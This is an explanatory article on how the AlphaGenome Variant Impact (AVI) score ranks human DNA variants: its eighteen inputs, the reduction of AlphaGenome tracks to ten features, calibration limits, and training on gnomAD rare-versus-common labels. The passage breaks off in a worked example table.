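# The AVI score: how AlphaGenome Atlas ranks DNA variants by predicted impact

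## Why a ranking of DNA variants was needed

The AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score ranks changes in human DNA by their predicted impact. On 8 September 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, published scores for all of the roughly 9 billion possible single-letter changes to the human genome. Researchers who have found thousands of such changes in a patient can use the scores to decide which to study first, although a high rank is not a diagnosis.

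DNA has two strands, each a long chain of chemical units that contain one of four bases, written as the letters A, C, G and T. An A on one strand always pairs with a T on the other, and a C with a G, so one letter is enough to name each pair. The human genome is about 3 billion base pairs long (Kohli and Avsec, 2026, *AlphaGenome Atlas*). A variant is any difference between a person's DNA and a standard sequence called the reference genome. A single-nucleotide variant (SNV) replaces one letter with another, and an indel inserts or deletes a few letters.

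The reference genome has one letter at each of its 3 billion positions, and any of three other letters could replace it, so about 9 billion SNVs are possible. SNVs are usually written as a position followed by the change. For example, chr9:128225994:G>A replaces the reference G at position 128,225,994 of chromosome 9 with an A. Nobody can list every possible indel, because an insertion can have any length and contain any letters.

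### How one letter does harm

About 2% of the genome is coding DNA, which encodes proteins. A cell copies a gene into RNA and then reads the RNA three letters at a time. Most triplets specify one amino acid, the building block of proteins. An SNV in coding DNA can therefore swap one amino acid for another (a missense variant) or create an early stop signal that cuts the protein short. It may also leave the protein unchanged, since several triplets can specify the same amino acid. In sickle cell anaemia, one changed letter swaps one amino acid in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. A single coding variant can also cause Tay-Sachs disease, according to *New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases* (Randolph and Hall, 2026).

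The other 98% is non-coding DNA, where variants do harm less directly. Some disrupt splicing, in which a cell cuts stretches out of an RNA copy and joins the rest before reading it. Short signals at the boundaries guide the cuts. An SNV can destroy one of these signals or create a false one, so the finished RNA lacks a piece or carries an extra one. The resulting protein is faulty, even though the variant may lie outside the letters that encode it.

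Variants can also disrupt gene expression, the amount of RNA and protein that a cell makes from a gene. Non-coding stretches of DNA near the gene's start (promoters) and others that may be far away (enhancers) control expression, largely by giving proteins called transcription factors a place to bind. These proteins can reach the DNA only if the cell leaves it loosely packed, or accessible. A variant that weakens a binding site may lower a gene's output in one kind of cell and have no effect in the rest of the body. Such a variant changes the amount of protein but not the protein itself. Randolph and Hall note that researchers have linked non-coding variants to some cancers.

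The change to a protein is the easiest of these effects to work out. Switzerland Omics (2026), in its account of the paper by Cheng and colleagues behind the AVI score, points out that a geneticist can often infer the altered protein directly from the changed triplet. Enhancers have no equivalent of the genetic code, the table that matches triplets to amino acids.

### Too many variants to test

A person's genome typically differs from the reference genome at four to five million places. Nearly all of these variants are harmless, and in a patient with a rare inherited disease perhaps one or two explain the illness, so laboratories filter the variants to find them. *Exploratory Whole-Genome Profiling of Greek Men with Oligozoospermia*, a study of men with low sperm counts, used the usual method. It first ran the Ensembl Variant Effect Predictor, a program that labels each variant by what it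 does to known genes. For one group of candidates, it kept only variants with labels that the program rates as high impact, such as a lost start signal, a new stop signal or a broken splice site, and discarded those found on more than 5% of chromosomes in reference populations.

Such a filter shortens the list quickly, partly by dropping almost everything in non-coding DNA. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Cardiovascular Genetics*, clinical interpretation also still concentrates on coding regions and the standard splice sites, although whole-genome sequencing detects variants in promoters and enhancers too. It is hard to tell which of the variants in promoters and enhancers matter.

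Coding variants are often hard to interpret too. About 86% of the missense variants in ClinVar, a public archive where laboratories deposit their judgements of variants, are "of uncertain significance", meaning the evidence does not support a verdict of harmful or harmless. Brotman Baty Institute's *New BBI Study Reveals Need for Gene-Specific Calibration in AI-Predicted Variant Effect* quotes this figure from the study it reports.

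Laboratory tests can show what an individual variant does. A team can edit the variant into cells, or build the altered sequence into a test construct, and measure what happens. *An Atlas of Variant Effects to understand the genome at nucleotide resolution* reports that researchers have mostly tested variants only after someone has found them in a person, and usually long after, while sequencing has turned up hundreds of millions of variants. It proposes using multiplexed assays, which measure every possible SNV in a gene or regulatory element in one experiment. These assays are a large advance, but covering nine billion SNVs would still take more than eleven million screens the size of one from the AVI project, which tested 796 variants in five cell lines. A regulatory variant may also act in only one cell type, so a screen in the wrong cells could miss its effect.

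### Earlier scores

Geneticists have long used computed scores to choose which variants to test, and they routinely looked up precomputed predictions well before 2026. DeepMind and its partners compared the AVI score with five of the older tools.

CADD gives one score to any variant, coding or non-coding. *HiFIseek* describes it as sorting variants into harmful and neutral using 60 annotations, which are facts already recorded about each position. CADD can underrate variants where little has been recorded, and it gives a variant the same score in every cell type.

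SpliceAI uses the DNA sequence around a variant to estimate the probability that the variant alters splicing. *Exploration of Tools for the Interpretation of Human Non-Coding Variants* lists this probability as SpliceAI's "delta score". Pangolin, a later model, also predicts whether a variant alters splicing, as well as how heavily cells in several tissues use a splice site. Neither model detects variants that cause harm only by changing an amino acid or an enhancer's activity.

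JARVIS scores non-coding variants by how likely they are to be pathogenic (disease-causing), based partly on how little a region varies among living people. It does not cover coding variants or identify the mechanism by which a variant acts. The GPN-Star models learn from the aligned genomes of many species which DNA letters have persisted through evolution at each position, and they score a variant by how unexpected its letter is. These scores can show that a position matters, but they reveal little about what it does or in which tissue.

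CADD, JARVIS and GPN-Star could rank a non-coding variant but did not show the mechanism by which it might act. SpliceAI and Pangolin predicted a mechanism, but only for variants that affect splicing.

### The model, the database and the score

AlphaGenome is a model that takes in up to 1 million letters of DNA and predicts what laboratory instruments would measure along that sequence: how accessible the DNA is, where transcription factors bind, how much RNA the cell makes and how it splices that RNA. Avsec and Latysheva (2025) announced it in *AlphaGenome* in June 2025, and *Nature* published the full paper, *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (2026), in January 2026. A "track" is the model's prediction along the sequence for one kind of measurement in one tissue or cell type. *Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory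 mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis*, a study of an inflammatory disease of the spine, counts 5,930 human tracks in 11 kinds of measurement.

To score a variant, a researcher runs the model twice, once with the reference letter and once with the new one, and compares the predictions. *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation* applies this method to one gene, *RHD*, which determines whether blood is Rh-positive. The study used a cell line that expresses the gene. Each variant's score is the logarithm of the ratio of predicted RNA output with the new letter to predicted output with the reference letter. Zero means no predicted change, and a negative score means lower predicted expression.

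The *Nature* paper *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* reports that AlphaGenome matched or beat the strongest outside models in 25 of 26 evaluations of variant effects. It also gives an example of what the tracks add to a score alone. In one type of leukaemia, three groups of non-coding mutations at different places around the gene *TAL1* increase the gene's activity, which helps drive the cancer. For one of these mutations, AlphaGenome predicted more of the chemical marks typical of active DNA at the mutation, fewer repressive marks near the start of *TAL1*, and more *TAL1* RNA. Earlier experiments had found a new enhancer at the site of the mutation. However, the researchers already knew the answer and had to choose which cell type to examine. They chose a kind of blood precursor cell as the closest match in the data to the cells in which the leukaemia begins.

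AlphaGenome deals mainly with gene regulation. For missense variants, DeepMind had an older model, AlphaMissense, which uses evolutionary and structural information about proteins to estimate how likely an amino acid swap is to matter. *AI-Guided Systems Neurogenomics in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* cautions that a high AlphaMissense score does not confirm damage to the protein. The score also does not distinguish a protein that has stopped working from one that has become overactive. AlphaMissense does not score variants that leave the amino acids unchanged, which include nearly all variants in non-coding DNA.

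Running AlphaGenome on a few variants is fairly easy; the ankylosing spondylitis study ran it on five. Nordic Life Science's *Google DeepMind’s new AI reads DNA’s ‘dark genome’* reports that the model takes about a second per variant. At that rate, a single machine would need about 285 years to process 9 billion variants. Researchers also had to use the model through a programming interface, which requires some coding, and SiliconANGLE reports that only about 9,000 had done so before September 2026.

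DeepMind computed AlphaGenome's predictions for every possible human SNV in advance and stored them in a database called AlphaGenome Atlas. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) gives its size as 1 petabyte, or a million gigabytes, more than 30 times that of the AlphaFold Database, the company's earlier collection of predicted protein structures. Randolph and Hall describe the Atlas as far less accurate than the AlphaFold Database. The Atlas also covers more than 100 million indels, which come from people whose DNA is in population databases such as the UK Biobank, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions for the effect of all 9 billion*.

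The Atlas holds an average of about 27,000 numbers for each variant. Switzerland Omics puts the count at roughly 15,000 without the "active-allele" scores, which record how active a stretch of DNA is rather than how much the variant changes it. The total exceeds the number of tracks partly because one RNA track yields a separate number for each gene near the variant. Looking up all 4 million of one patient's variants would return more than 100 billion numbers. These would be useful for detailed questions, such as whether a given variant reduces a given gene's output in liver cells, but of little help in deciding which variant to examine first.

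The AVI score is designed for that decision. A separate, much smaller model summarizes the AlphaGenome predictions for a variant in a few values, then combines them with the AlphaMissense score and some other evidence into one number. The table of AVI scores for all SNVs is 88.5 gigabytes, less than a ten-thousandth the size of the Atlas. Like a CADD score, a variant's AVI score is the same for every cell type, so a researcher who wants to know where in the body the variant acts has to go back to the underlying predictions.

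AlphaGenome is a model that predicts measurements from DNA sequence, AlphaGenome Atlas is a database of its stored predictions, and the AVI score is a ranking that DeepMind derived from some of those predictions and other data. Good performance by the AVI score therefore does not necessarily show that AlphaGenome works well, because that performance could be due to AlphaMissense or another input.

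A successor model with its own atlas adds to the confusion. The AVI scores of September 2026 come from the first AlphaGenome, and Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) announced the successor on 11 November 2026 in *AlphaGenome 2*. The first model was trained mostly on bulk samples, which blend the signals of many cells, and it is poor at telling closely related cell types apart (Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues, *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*). The new model was also trained on measurements of single cells. Its atlas covers nearly 7 million variants, most of them common in the population.

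## What goes into the score

The AVI model takes in 18 numbers for each variant. Ten summarize AlphaGenome's predictions about gene regulation. The other eight describe damage to proteins, how little the position has changed during evolution, and whether the variant is an insertion or a deletion. Switzerland Omics gives the full list, which does not include the cell type, the gene affected or how common the variant is in people.

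### From DNA sequence to one number per experiment

Cheng and colleagues use chr9:128225994:G>A as one of their examples. For each track, AlphaGenome produces two profiles, or rows of values along the DNA, one with the reference G and one with the A. Google DeepMind's *How variant scoring works* explains how the software turns each pair into a single number. The guide now describes AlphaGenome 2, but its gene expression rule is a log ratio like the one in the *RHD* study, which used the first model. The other rules have probably changed little.

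The software first discards everything outside a region that suits the measurement. For accessibility it keeps 501 letters centred on the variant. For RNA it keeps a gene's exons, the parts that remain in the finished RNA, even if the gene lies hundreds of thousands of letters away. It then adds up or averages the values in the region and compares the two versions. For accessibility, the score is

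log₂ [(altered total + 1) / (reference total + 1)].

If the predicted signal adds up to 99 with the G and 49 with the A, the score is log₂(50/100), or −1, meaning the signal has roughly halved. Adding 1 to each total stops tiny signals from producing large scores. For example, a fourfold rise from 0.01 to 0.04 scores only about 0.04.

The rule for RNA uses the natural logarithm and a much smaller added constant, 0.001, so a halving scores about −0.69. Scores for different kinds of measurement are therefore on different scales, and the AVI model has to learn how much weight to give each.

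Some of the 27,000 numbers for an average variant are active-allele scores. For these, the software takes the larger of the predictions for the two alleles instead of their difference. These scores can distinguish a variant that halves a strong signal from one that halves a weak signal, although both have the same log ratio.

### The ten AlphaGenome features

AVI has one input, or feature, for each of ten modalities (kinds of measurement). For each one, the table gives the region the software compares and whether AlphaGenome's own score is signed, with positive for an increase and negative for a decrease.

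| Feature | What the experiment measures | Region compared | Signed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNase-seq | How accessible the DNA is, from where an enzyme can cut it | 501 letters around the variant | Yes |
| ATAC-seq | How accessible the DNA is, from where an enzyme can insert tags | 501 letters around the variant | Yes |
| Transcription-factor ChIP-seq | Where a given transcription factor binds | 501 letters around the variant | Yes |
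| Histone-mark ChIP-seq | Where histones, the proteins that DNA winds around, carry a given chemical mark | 2,001 letters around the variant | Yes |
| CAGE | Where RNA copies begin, and how many there are | 501 letters around the variant | Yes |
| PRO-cap | Where the cell is starting new RNA copies | No current rule, as AlphaGenome 2 does not predict PRO-cap | – |
| RNA-seq | How much RNA a gene yields | The gene's exons | Yes |
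| Polyadenylation | Where an RNA copy ends and receives its tail | 400-letter windows around the possible ends | No |
| Splicing | Where the cell cuts and joins RNA, and how often | The whole gene, or its main splice sites | No |
| Contact maps | Which stretches of DNA lie close together when folded | 1 million letters around the variant | No |

The ten features overlap. DNase-seq and ATAC-seq measure the same property with different enzymes, and CAGE, PRO-cap and RNA-seq all reflect how actively the cell copies a gene into RNA. A variant that shuts down a promoter could change six or seven features at once. The features also come from a single model, so an error in AlphaGenome's predictions can affect several of them. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent experiments.

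The regions matter most for distant enhancers. If a variant weakens an enhancer 100,000 letters from the gene it controls, the accessibility and binding features show the change at the enhancer, while the fall in the gene's output appears mainly in the RNA-seq feature.

### The rule of reduction

Switzerland Omics names the ten features but does not give the rule for reducing thousands of numbers to ten, and DeepMind's guide to variant scoring does not cover AVI. The rule could be to take the largest value in each modality, the average, or something else.

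For splicing, Google DeepMind's *Scoring variants on their splicing effect* recommends merging three scores: the change in the probability that a position is a splice site, the change in how heavily the cell uses the site, and the change in how often it joins a particular pair of sites. According to Google DeepMind's *FAQs*, the user takes the largest absolute value of each and divides the third by five before combining them. The third is presumably divided because it is a difference between logarithms and can exceed 1, while the first two are differences between fractions and cannot. The Atlas offers a merged splicing score as a separate download, and AVI's splicing feature is probably the same score.

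The other nine features may well be largest absolute values too. The preprint *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (July 2026) cites advice from AlphaGenome's developers not to average across tracks, because averaging dilutes the signal. The AVI model's design also suggests unsigned values. One part of the model never gives its inputs negative weights, so with signed inputs it would score a variant that halves a gene's output below one that does nothing. This evidence is indirect, and Cheng and colleagues may have used a different rule.

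### What the reduction discards

AlphaGenome labels every number in its raw output. An example batch in Google DeepMind's *Batch variant scoring* produces a table of 121,956 rows, with columns for the gene, the tissue or cell type, the kind of experiment and, where relevant, the transcription factor or histone mark. The ten features keep only one of these labels, the kind of experiment.

*Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS* (2026) describes a system of AI agents for interpreting SNVs that considers transcription factors separately. Its developers left the AVI score out of the system's decisions because the score could not help ARGUS choose between factors. For example, they looked at rs6983267, a variant in a region of chromosome 8 that geneticists associate with the cancer gene *MYC*. In AlphaGenome's tracks, which also separate the factors, the largest predicted change was 0.206 for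 SP1 and 0.107 for RAD21, with large differences between cell types. The variant's AVI score was 0.570 for every factor.

If the features are absolute values, they also omit the direction of the effect. The leukaemia mutations near *TAL1* do harm by raising that gene's activity. A variant that lowered it by the same ratio would have the same RNA-seq feature, but there would be no reason to expect it to drive that cancer.

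Losing the identity of the gene may harm the ranking more. People can lose half the output of many genes without falling ill, but the same loss in other genes causes severe disease. The RNA-seq feature has the same value in both cases. If it is a maximum over all nearby genes, that value may even come from a gene unrelated to the patient's illness.

The effect of discarding the cell type depends on how the tracks are combined into one feature. Suppose AlphaGenome has 300 accessibility tracks, and a variant reduces accessibility to a quarter in one rare cell type, a score of −2, but scores 0.01 in each of the other 299 tracks. A second variant scores 0.1 in all 300 tracks, a rise of about 7%. If the feature is the largest absolute value, it is 2 for the first variant and 0.1 for the second. If the feature is the average absolute value, it is about 0.017 for the first variant and 0.1 for the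 second, so averaging almost entirely hides the strong effect in the rare cell type.

Because AVI takes the maximum across hundreds of tracks, it can probably give a high score to a variant that matters in only one cell type, provided that AlphaGenome predicts the effect. However, one of those tracks may show a large change by mistake, and the maximum keeps that error, whereas an average would dilute it.

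A maximum can also fail to distinguish between variants. *GIA* (2026), a study of DNA sites whose chemical marks change with age, used AlphaGenome's quantile scores, which give a variant's percentile among background variants and cannot exceed 1. All 15 variants scored at the most frequently recurring sites had a maximum RNA-seq quantile of at least 0.95, even when only blood tracks were counted. These values were too close to 1 to rank the variants, so the researchers used raw chromatin scores instead. AVI avoids this problem because its features are raw log ratios, which are not capped at 1.

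No rule can help if AlphaGenome lacks a track for the relevant cell type or predicts that track badly. Its predictions may be poor for rare cell types, which contribute little to the bulk samples it was trained on. A variant that acts only in cells with missing or poorly predicted tracks could have ten features close to zero.

### Why a regulatory model needs eight more inputs

AlphaGenome predicts a variant's effects up to the level of RNA, but not its effects on proteins. The sickle cell variant causes harm by changing one amino acid in haemoglobin, and it need not change how much haemoglobin RNA the cell makes or how the cell splices it. All ten AlphaGenome features could be close to zero for this variant, even though it is one of the best-known harmful ones. AVI therefore also uses the AlphaMissense score.

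Three yes-or-no flags from the Ensembl Variant Effect Predictor mark kinds of protein damage that AlphaMissense does not score. The first marks a new stop signal or a frameshift. A frameshift is an indel whose length is not a multiple of three, so the cell reads all the later letters in the wrong triplets. The second flag marks the loss of the start signal. The third marks the loss of the normal stop signal, after which the cell keeps adding amino acids past the protein's usual end. The first flag has the same value for a new stop signal near the start of a gene, which removes almost the whole protein, as for one just before the end, which may remove only a few amino acids.

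Two inputs measure conservation. PhastCons 470-way uses an alignment of 470 mammalian genomes to estimate the probability that a position lies in a slowly changing stretch of DNA. The other uses the Zoonomia project's alignment of 241 genomes. If mammals have kept the same letter at a position for tens of millions of years, changes there have probably done harm, whatever the mechanism or cell type. Conservation can therefore raise the score of a variant whose effect AlphaGenome misses, including one that acts only in a rare cell type.

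It cannot do this everywhere, because some human enhancers evolved recently, and a variant in one of them may be harmful even if the position varies freely among other mammals. Both measures also give one value per position, so all three possible SNVs at a position have the same two values, and only the other inputs can distinguish them.

The last two inputs record whether the variant is an insertion or a deletion. Both are zero for every SNV, so only the other 16 inputs affect the 9 billion SNV scores. For an indel, the reference and altered sequences differ in length, so the software must align them before comparing them. Under the rule in Google DeepMind's guide, it counts the signal at deleted letters as zero in the altered profile. A deletion in active DNA therefore shows some loss of signal even if it has no effect on the letters around it. For inserted letters, the software uses the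 highest signal within the insertion. The two indel inputs let the AVI model adjust for these effects. AlphaGenome's indel scores had a more serious problem until a fix came out on 14 July 2026, as the miscalibration preprint notes. The fix did not affect SNVs.

### How reliable AlphaGenome's effect scores are

*Predicting non-coding variant effects with AlphaGenome* (Murphy, Nagai and Koo, 2026) describes two trade-offs in models that predict the effects of DNA sequence. One is between predicting many kinds of measurement and specializing in one, and the other is between covering long stretches of DNA and resolving single letters. The paper credits AlphaGenome's design with addressing both. However, AlphaGenome's developers had noted that its predictions may still get worse the further a regulatory element is from its gene.

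The miscalibration preprint examined this with data from a 2019 experiment by Kircher and colleagues. They made every possible SNV in a set of promoters and enhancers, attached each altered copy to a reporter gene, whose output is easy to measure, and put the constructs into cells. The preprint compares AlphaGenome's RNA-seq scores with the experimental results for 20,549 variants in 15 of these elements.

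The first comparison concerns spread, or how far a typical variant's effect lies from the middle value for its element. If AlphaGenome's scale were right, the predicted spread divided by the measured spread would be about 1 at every element. It ranged from 0.03 to 5.79. Within 500 letters of a gene's start the median ratio was 2.3, so AlphaGenome predicted effects that were too varied. At 10,000 letters or more the median was 0.1, so it predicted almost no differences where the experiment found plenty. These are some of the elements:

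| Element | Letters from the gene's start | Predicted spread ÷ measured spread | Rank correlation between predicted and measured effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HBB* | 47 | 5.79 | 0.46 |
| *TERT* | 65 | 1.19 | 0.52 |
| *LDLR* | 79 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| *RET* | 9,710 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| *BCL11A* | 58,414 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| *SORT1* | 122,967 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| *MYC* | 335,101 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A raw score of 0.1 would thus be ordinary at many promoters but extreme at the *SORT1* enhancer. In the preprint, ranking the pooled variants from all 15 elements by the size of the raw score gave an area under the curve (AUC) of about 0.56. The AUC is the chance that a variant with a measured effect ranks above one without, and guessing gives 0.5. Rescaling each score by the spread at its own element raised the AUC only to 0.59, a gain that could be due to chance with so few elements.

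The result for distant enhancers could also reflect a difference between reporter experiments and the genome. In a reporter experiment, the enhancer sits close to the reporter gene. In the genome, the *SORT1* enhancer is about 123,000 letters from the start of *SORT1* and may share control of the gene with other elements, so the same variant could have a large effect in the experiment and a small one in a person. AlphaGenome predicts activity in the genome, so its predictions would then look too small at long distances even if they were correct. The preprint acknowledges that a reporter's output need not match that of the native gene, but still attributes the gap between prediction and measurement to the model. Gayoso and colleagues, who work at DeepMind, also point out that these experiments test DNA outside its natural packaging.

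This objection is weaker against the rank correlations, because an enhancer's most sensitive letters should be much the same wherever the enhancer sits. The median correlation across the 15 elements is only 0.19, and none of the five elements 10,000 or more letters from a gene exceeds that. Five of the eight nearest to a gene reach 0.37 or higher. The preprint concludes that AlphaGenome ranks variants well within an element, but its results support this only for some promoters. The low correlations may be partly due to the method. The author used the largest change across about 400 RNA tracks instead of the track that best matched the cells in each experiment, and did not test the accessibility or binding scores. If AVI's RNA-seq feature is also a maximum across tracks, the result applies to it fairly directly.

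The preprint's best-known example, the common cancer mutation *TERT* C228T, looks better for AlphaGenome than the author suggests. The mutation creates a new binding site in the *TERT* promoter. In cells from a brain tumour, it had the largest measured effect of 777 variants. AlphaGenome predicted the right direction and ranked it 14th, which is in the top 2% and good enough for someone who wants a shortlist to test.

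Other laboratory evidence is narrower. The *RHD* study covered one gene in one cell line, so it cannot show whether scores are comparable between genes. The splicing scores have better support. In DeepMind and its partners' own screen of 796 variants, the merged score did slightly better than SpliceAI and Pangolin, though that screen also covered only one gene.

### Which errors reach the AVI score

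An error that scales every prediction in one modality by the same factor does little harm to the score. If AlphaGenome overestimated every change in accessibility threefold, the AVI model could compensate by learning a weight one third as large.

An error that varies with distance is harder to correct, because none of the 18 inputs records how far the variant is from a gene. A single weight for RNA-seq would be too large at promoters or too small at distant enhancers. AVI may partly compensate, since it adjusts its weights to each variant's combination of inputs. For instance, a strong change in accessibility with little change in CAGE suggests an enhancer rather than a promoter, and the model could learn to treat a small RNA-seq value differently there. It can also rely on accessibility, which is less affected by distance. In a separate analysis of 4,800 control variants, the miscalibration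 preprint found that the spread of AlphaGenome's RNA-seq scores shrank about 25-fold between promoters and positions 100,000 letters away, while the spread of its accessibility scores shrank only about twofold. Running AVI on the same 15 elements would show how much of the distance problem remains.

Reweighting helps less where AlphaGenome misranks variants within an enhancer. Conservation may correct the ranking if the important DNA letters have been preserved through evolution. Otherwise the error carries over into AVI, as does AlphaGenome's failure to detect an effect in a cell type it predicts poorly.

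The AVI model also cannot recover the labels that the reduction removes. Two variants with the same 18 inputs get the same score, even if one silences an essential gene in the heart and the other slightly overactivates a dispensable gene in the skin.

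## How the score is learned from population data

The AVI model needs examples with known answers to learn how to weigh its 18 inputs. Laboratories have not measured the effects of enough variants to supply them, so Cheng and colleagues used how common each variant is in people as a substitute. The model learns to separate rare variants from more common ones. Its training labels do not record which variants cause disease.

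Over many generations, natural selection keeps seriously harmful variants rare, because people who carry them tend to have fewer surviving children and so pass on fewer copies. Harmless variants can drift to any frequency. Rare variants should therefore include a larger share of harmful ones than common variants do.

### Labelling variants as rare or common

The examples come from version 4.1 of the Genome Aggregation Database (gnomAD), which pools DNA sequences from hundreds of thousands of people. gnomAD lists each variant's allele frequency, which is the share of sampled chromosomes that carry the variant. According to Switzerland Omics, Cheng and colleagues label a variant "proxy impactful" if its filtering allele frequency is below 0.001, and "proxy neutral" if it is at least 0.001 but below 0.999. A frequency of 0.001 means one chromosome in 1,000, or about one carrier in 500 people,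 because everyone has two copies of most chromosomes.

The filtering allele frequency is a deliberately low estimate of a variant's true frequency, which allows for chance. ClaudSkills, a website of technical guides, defines it as the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval. Suppose gnomAD has 3,000 chromosomes from one ancestry group and three of them carry a variant. The observed frequency is 0.001, but three copies could easily occur by chance, so the lower bound is only about 0.0003. The variant would need seven copies to count as common. With 40,000 chromosomes, it would need about 52 copies, an observed frequency of 0.0013.

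A variant therefore gets the "proxy neutral" label only when there is good evidence that it is common. The "proxy impactful" label covers nearly all other variants, including some that are common in groups with few samples in gnomAD.

gnomAD calculates the filtering frequency separately for each ancestry group, and Cheng and colleagues use the highest value. This matters for a variant that has a frequency of 1% in a group that makes up 5% of the sample and is absent elsewhere. Its overall frequency is 0.0005, which would count as rare, but the highest group frequency puts it in the neutral class. gnomAD leaves out of this comparison some groups that descend from a small number of founders, because chance can make a harmful variant common in them. For example, about 1% of chromosomes in Ashkenazi Jews carry an insertion that causes Tay-Sachs disease, and the insertion is much rarer in most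 other groups. If gnomAD included Ashkenazi Jews in the comparison, this insertion would count as neutral.

Clinical geneticists use the filtering frequency to rule out variants that are too common to cause a given disease. The frequency limit depends on how many people have the disease, what share of cases one variant could explain and how often carriers fall ill. For example, a disease might affect one person in 10,000, with a single copy of a variant enough to cause it. If no variant explains more than 5% of cases and half of carriers fall ill, the formula in ClaudSkills gives a limit of 0.0001 × 0.05 ÷ (0.5 × 2), or 0.000005. AVI's cut-off is 200 times higher, so its "impactful" class contains many variants that are too common to cause such a disease.

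The upper limit of 0.999 probably removes positions where the reference genome has a very rare letter, so almost everyone carries the "variant".

Switzerland Omics calls the 0.001 cut-off pragmatic but somewhat arbitrary, because frequency is continuous. A variant at 0.0011 gets the same label as one at 0.5, but the opposite label from one at 0.0009. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* describes a model that also learns from population variants that it treats as benign, but weights each one according to its allele frequency.

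All the training examples are variants that gnomAD has found in at least one person. A variant that kills every embryo that carries it will almost never be among them, so AVI has to extrapolate to the most severe effects from milder ones. Some older tools use the gaps in population data instead. *Exploration of Tools for the Interpretation of Human Non-Coding Variants* lists one called Orion, which looks for non-coding regions with unusually little variation and treats this as a sign of selection. Orion needs a file of mutation rates, since a region may also have few variants simply because it seldom mutates.

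### What the matching prevents

Differences in mutation rate can also bias AVI. A C just before a G changes to a T roughly ten times as often as a typical letter mutates. The same change therefore arises independently in many people, which makes it more common. Such variants are more likely to pass the 0.001 cut-off than other variants that are equally harmful.

The AVI model has no input for the DNA letters around a variant, but it could learn mutation rates indirectly. For example, promoters are rich in C–G pairs, and several AlphaGenome features tend to be large there. An input could then seem to predict whether a variant is rare or common when it only reflects how fast the nearby letters mutate.

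To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues balance the rare and common SNVs within 96 groups. Each group contains one type of change with a particular neighbouring letter on each side. There are 12 ways to replace one letter with another, but a G-to-A change on one strand is a C-to-T change on the other, which leaves six types. With four possible letters on each side, the total is 6 × 4 × 4 = 96. A type of change that occurs unusually often is then equally represented in both classes, so the model can't use it to tell them apart.

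The mutation rate depends on more than three letters of DNA. A C before a G mutates often mainly because cells attach a methyl group, a small chemical tag, to the C. In many promoters they do not, so C-to-T changes at these sites arise less often than they do elsewhere, even though both belong to the same group. The promoter changes are therefore more likely to be rare for reasons unrelated to harm, and AVI might score some of them too high. Switzerland Omics describes no correction for methylation.

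Cheng and colleagues also balance indels of up to 10 letters by length. Longer indels arise less often than short ones, and sequencing is more likely to miss them, so they look rare in gnomAD whatever their effect. Long deletions also tend to have large AlphaGenome scores, since the software counts the signal at deleted letters as zero. Without this balancing, the model could learn to associate large scores with rarity only because both are related to length.

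Matching also hides real differences in average harm. If eight-letter deletions are usually worse than one-letter deletions, the balanced data don't show this directly. AVI can learn the difference only if it is reflected in other inputs, such as the predicted changes in splicing or accessibility.

### The formula

The simplest model would multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the results. A given splicing change would then add the same amount to every variant's score, even though it may matter more at a conserved position. Cheng and colleagues therefore combined a fixed linear part with a hypernetwork, a neural network that produces weights for another calculation. In slightly simpler notation than Switzerland Omics uses, the formula is

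s = g · x + c + w(h) · x + b(h) + o(v).

The dot means that the model multiplies each input by its own weight and adds the products.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | The raw AVI score, which can be any positive or negative number |
| x | The 16 biological inputs: ten AlphaGenome features, the AlphaMissense score, two conservation measures and three protein-damage flags |
| v | The two yes-or-no inputs for insertions and deletions |
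| g | 16 fixed weights, the same for every variant |
| c | A fixed constant |
| h | The network's internal summary of x and v, a list of 16 or 32 numbers |
| w(h) | 16 more weights, which the network calculates from h for each variant |
| b(h) | A constant that the network also calculates from h for each variant |
| o(v) | A small adjustment for insertions and deletions |

The network computes the weights w(h) from the inputs x, and the formula then applies those weights to the same inputs. A variant with a strong splicing prediction might have a high weight on splicing, while another might have a high weight on conservation or AlphaMissense.

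The part of the network that produces h, called the encoder, has two layers of 16 or 32 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum and passes it through a function called GELU, which leaves large positive values almost unchanged and moves large negative ones close to zero. To keep the encoder from fitting chance patterns in the data, the software switches off a random 40% of the units at each training step (dropout) and slightly penalizes large values in the layers. Even with 32 units per layer, the model has about 2,300 adjustable numbers by a rough count, far too few to memorize a large set of variants.

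The weights w(h) are always positive because the network passes each one through either the exponential function or the similar softplus function, ln(1 + eᶻ). For a given set of weights, a larger predicted change in splicing can therefore only raise the network's part of the score. This assumes that a molecular change either adds to a variant's impact or has no effect on it. The total score can still fall when an input rises, because the change in input also alters the weights. Switzerland Omics mentions no similar limit on the fixed weights g.

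### Training and averaging

During training, the software converts the raw score into a probability that the variant belongs to the "proxy impactful" class:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

It then calculates a loss, which measures how wrong the probability is. The loss is −ln(p) for a rare variant and −ln(1 − p) for a common one, a standard formula called binary cross-entropy. A confident wrong prediction produces a much larger loss than an uncertain one. An optimizer called AdamW adjusts the fixed weights and the network in many small steps to reduce the average loss.

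After training, AVI keeps s and discards the probability p. That probability would be misleading outside the training set because Cheng and colleagues balanced the rare and common classes, whereas rare variants far outnumber common ones in gnomAD.

The released score is the average of s across six models, which differ in encoder size, in whether they use the exponential or softplus curve, and in how they limit the constant b(h). Averaging reduces the influence of any one model's quirks. Cheng and colleagues chose the six from a larger set trained with different settings and data samples. Switzerland Omics does not report how they chose them. If they chose the models that did best on clinical variants, clinical labels would have influenced the score indirectly.

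The following example uses invented numbers and three inputs instead of 16. Variants A and B are SNVs with the same predicted changes in splicing and accessibility, but A is at a much more conserved position.

| | Value for A | Value for B | Fixed weight | Network's weight for A | Network's weight for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splicing | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
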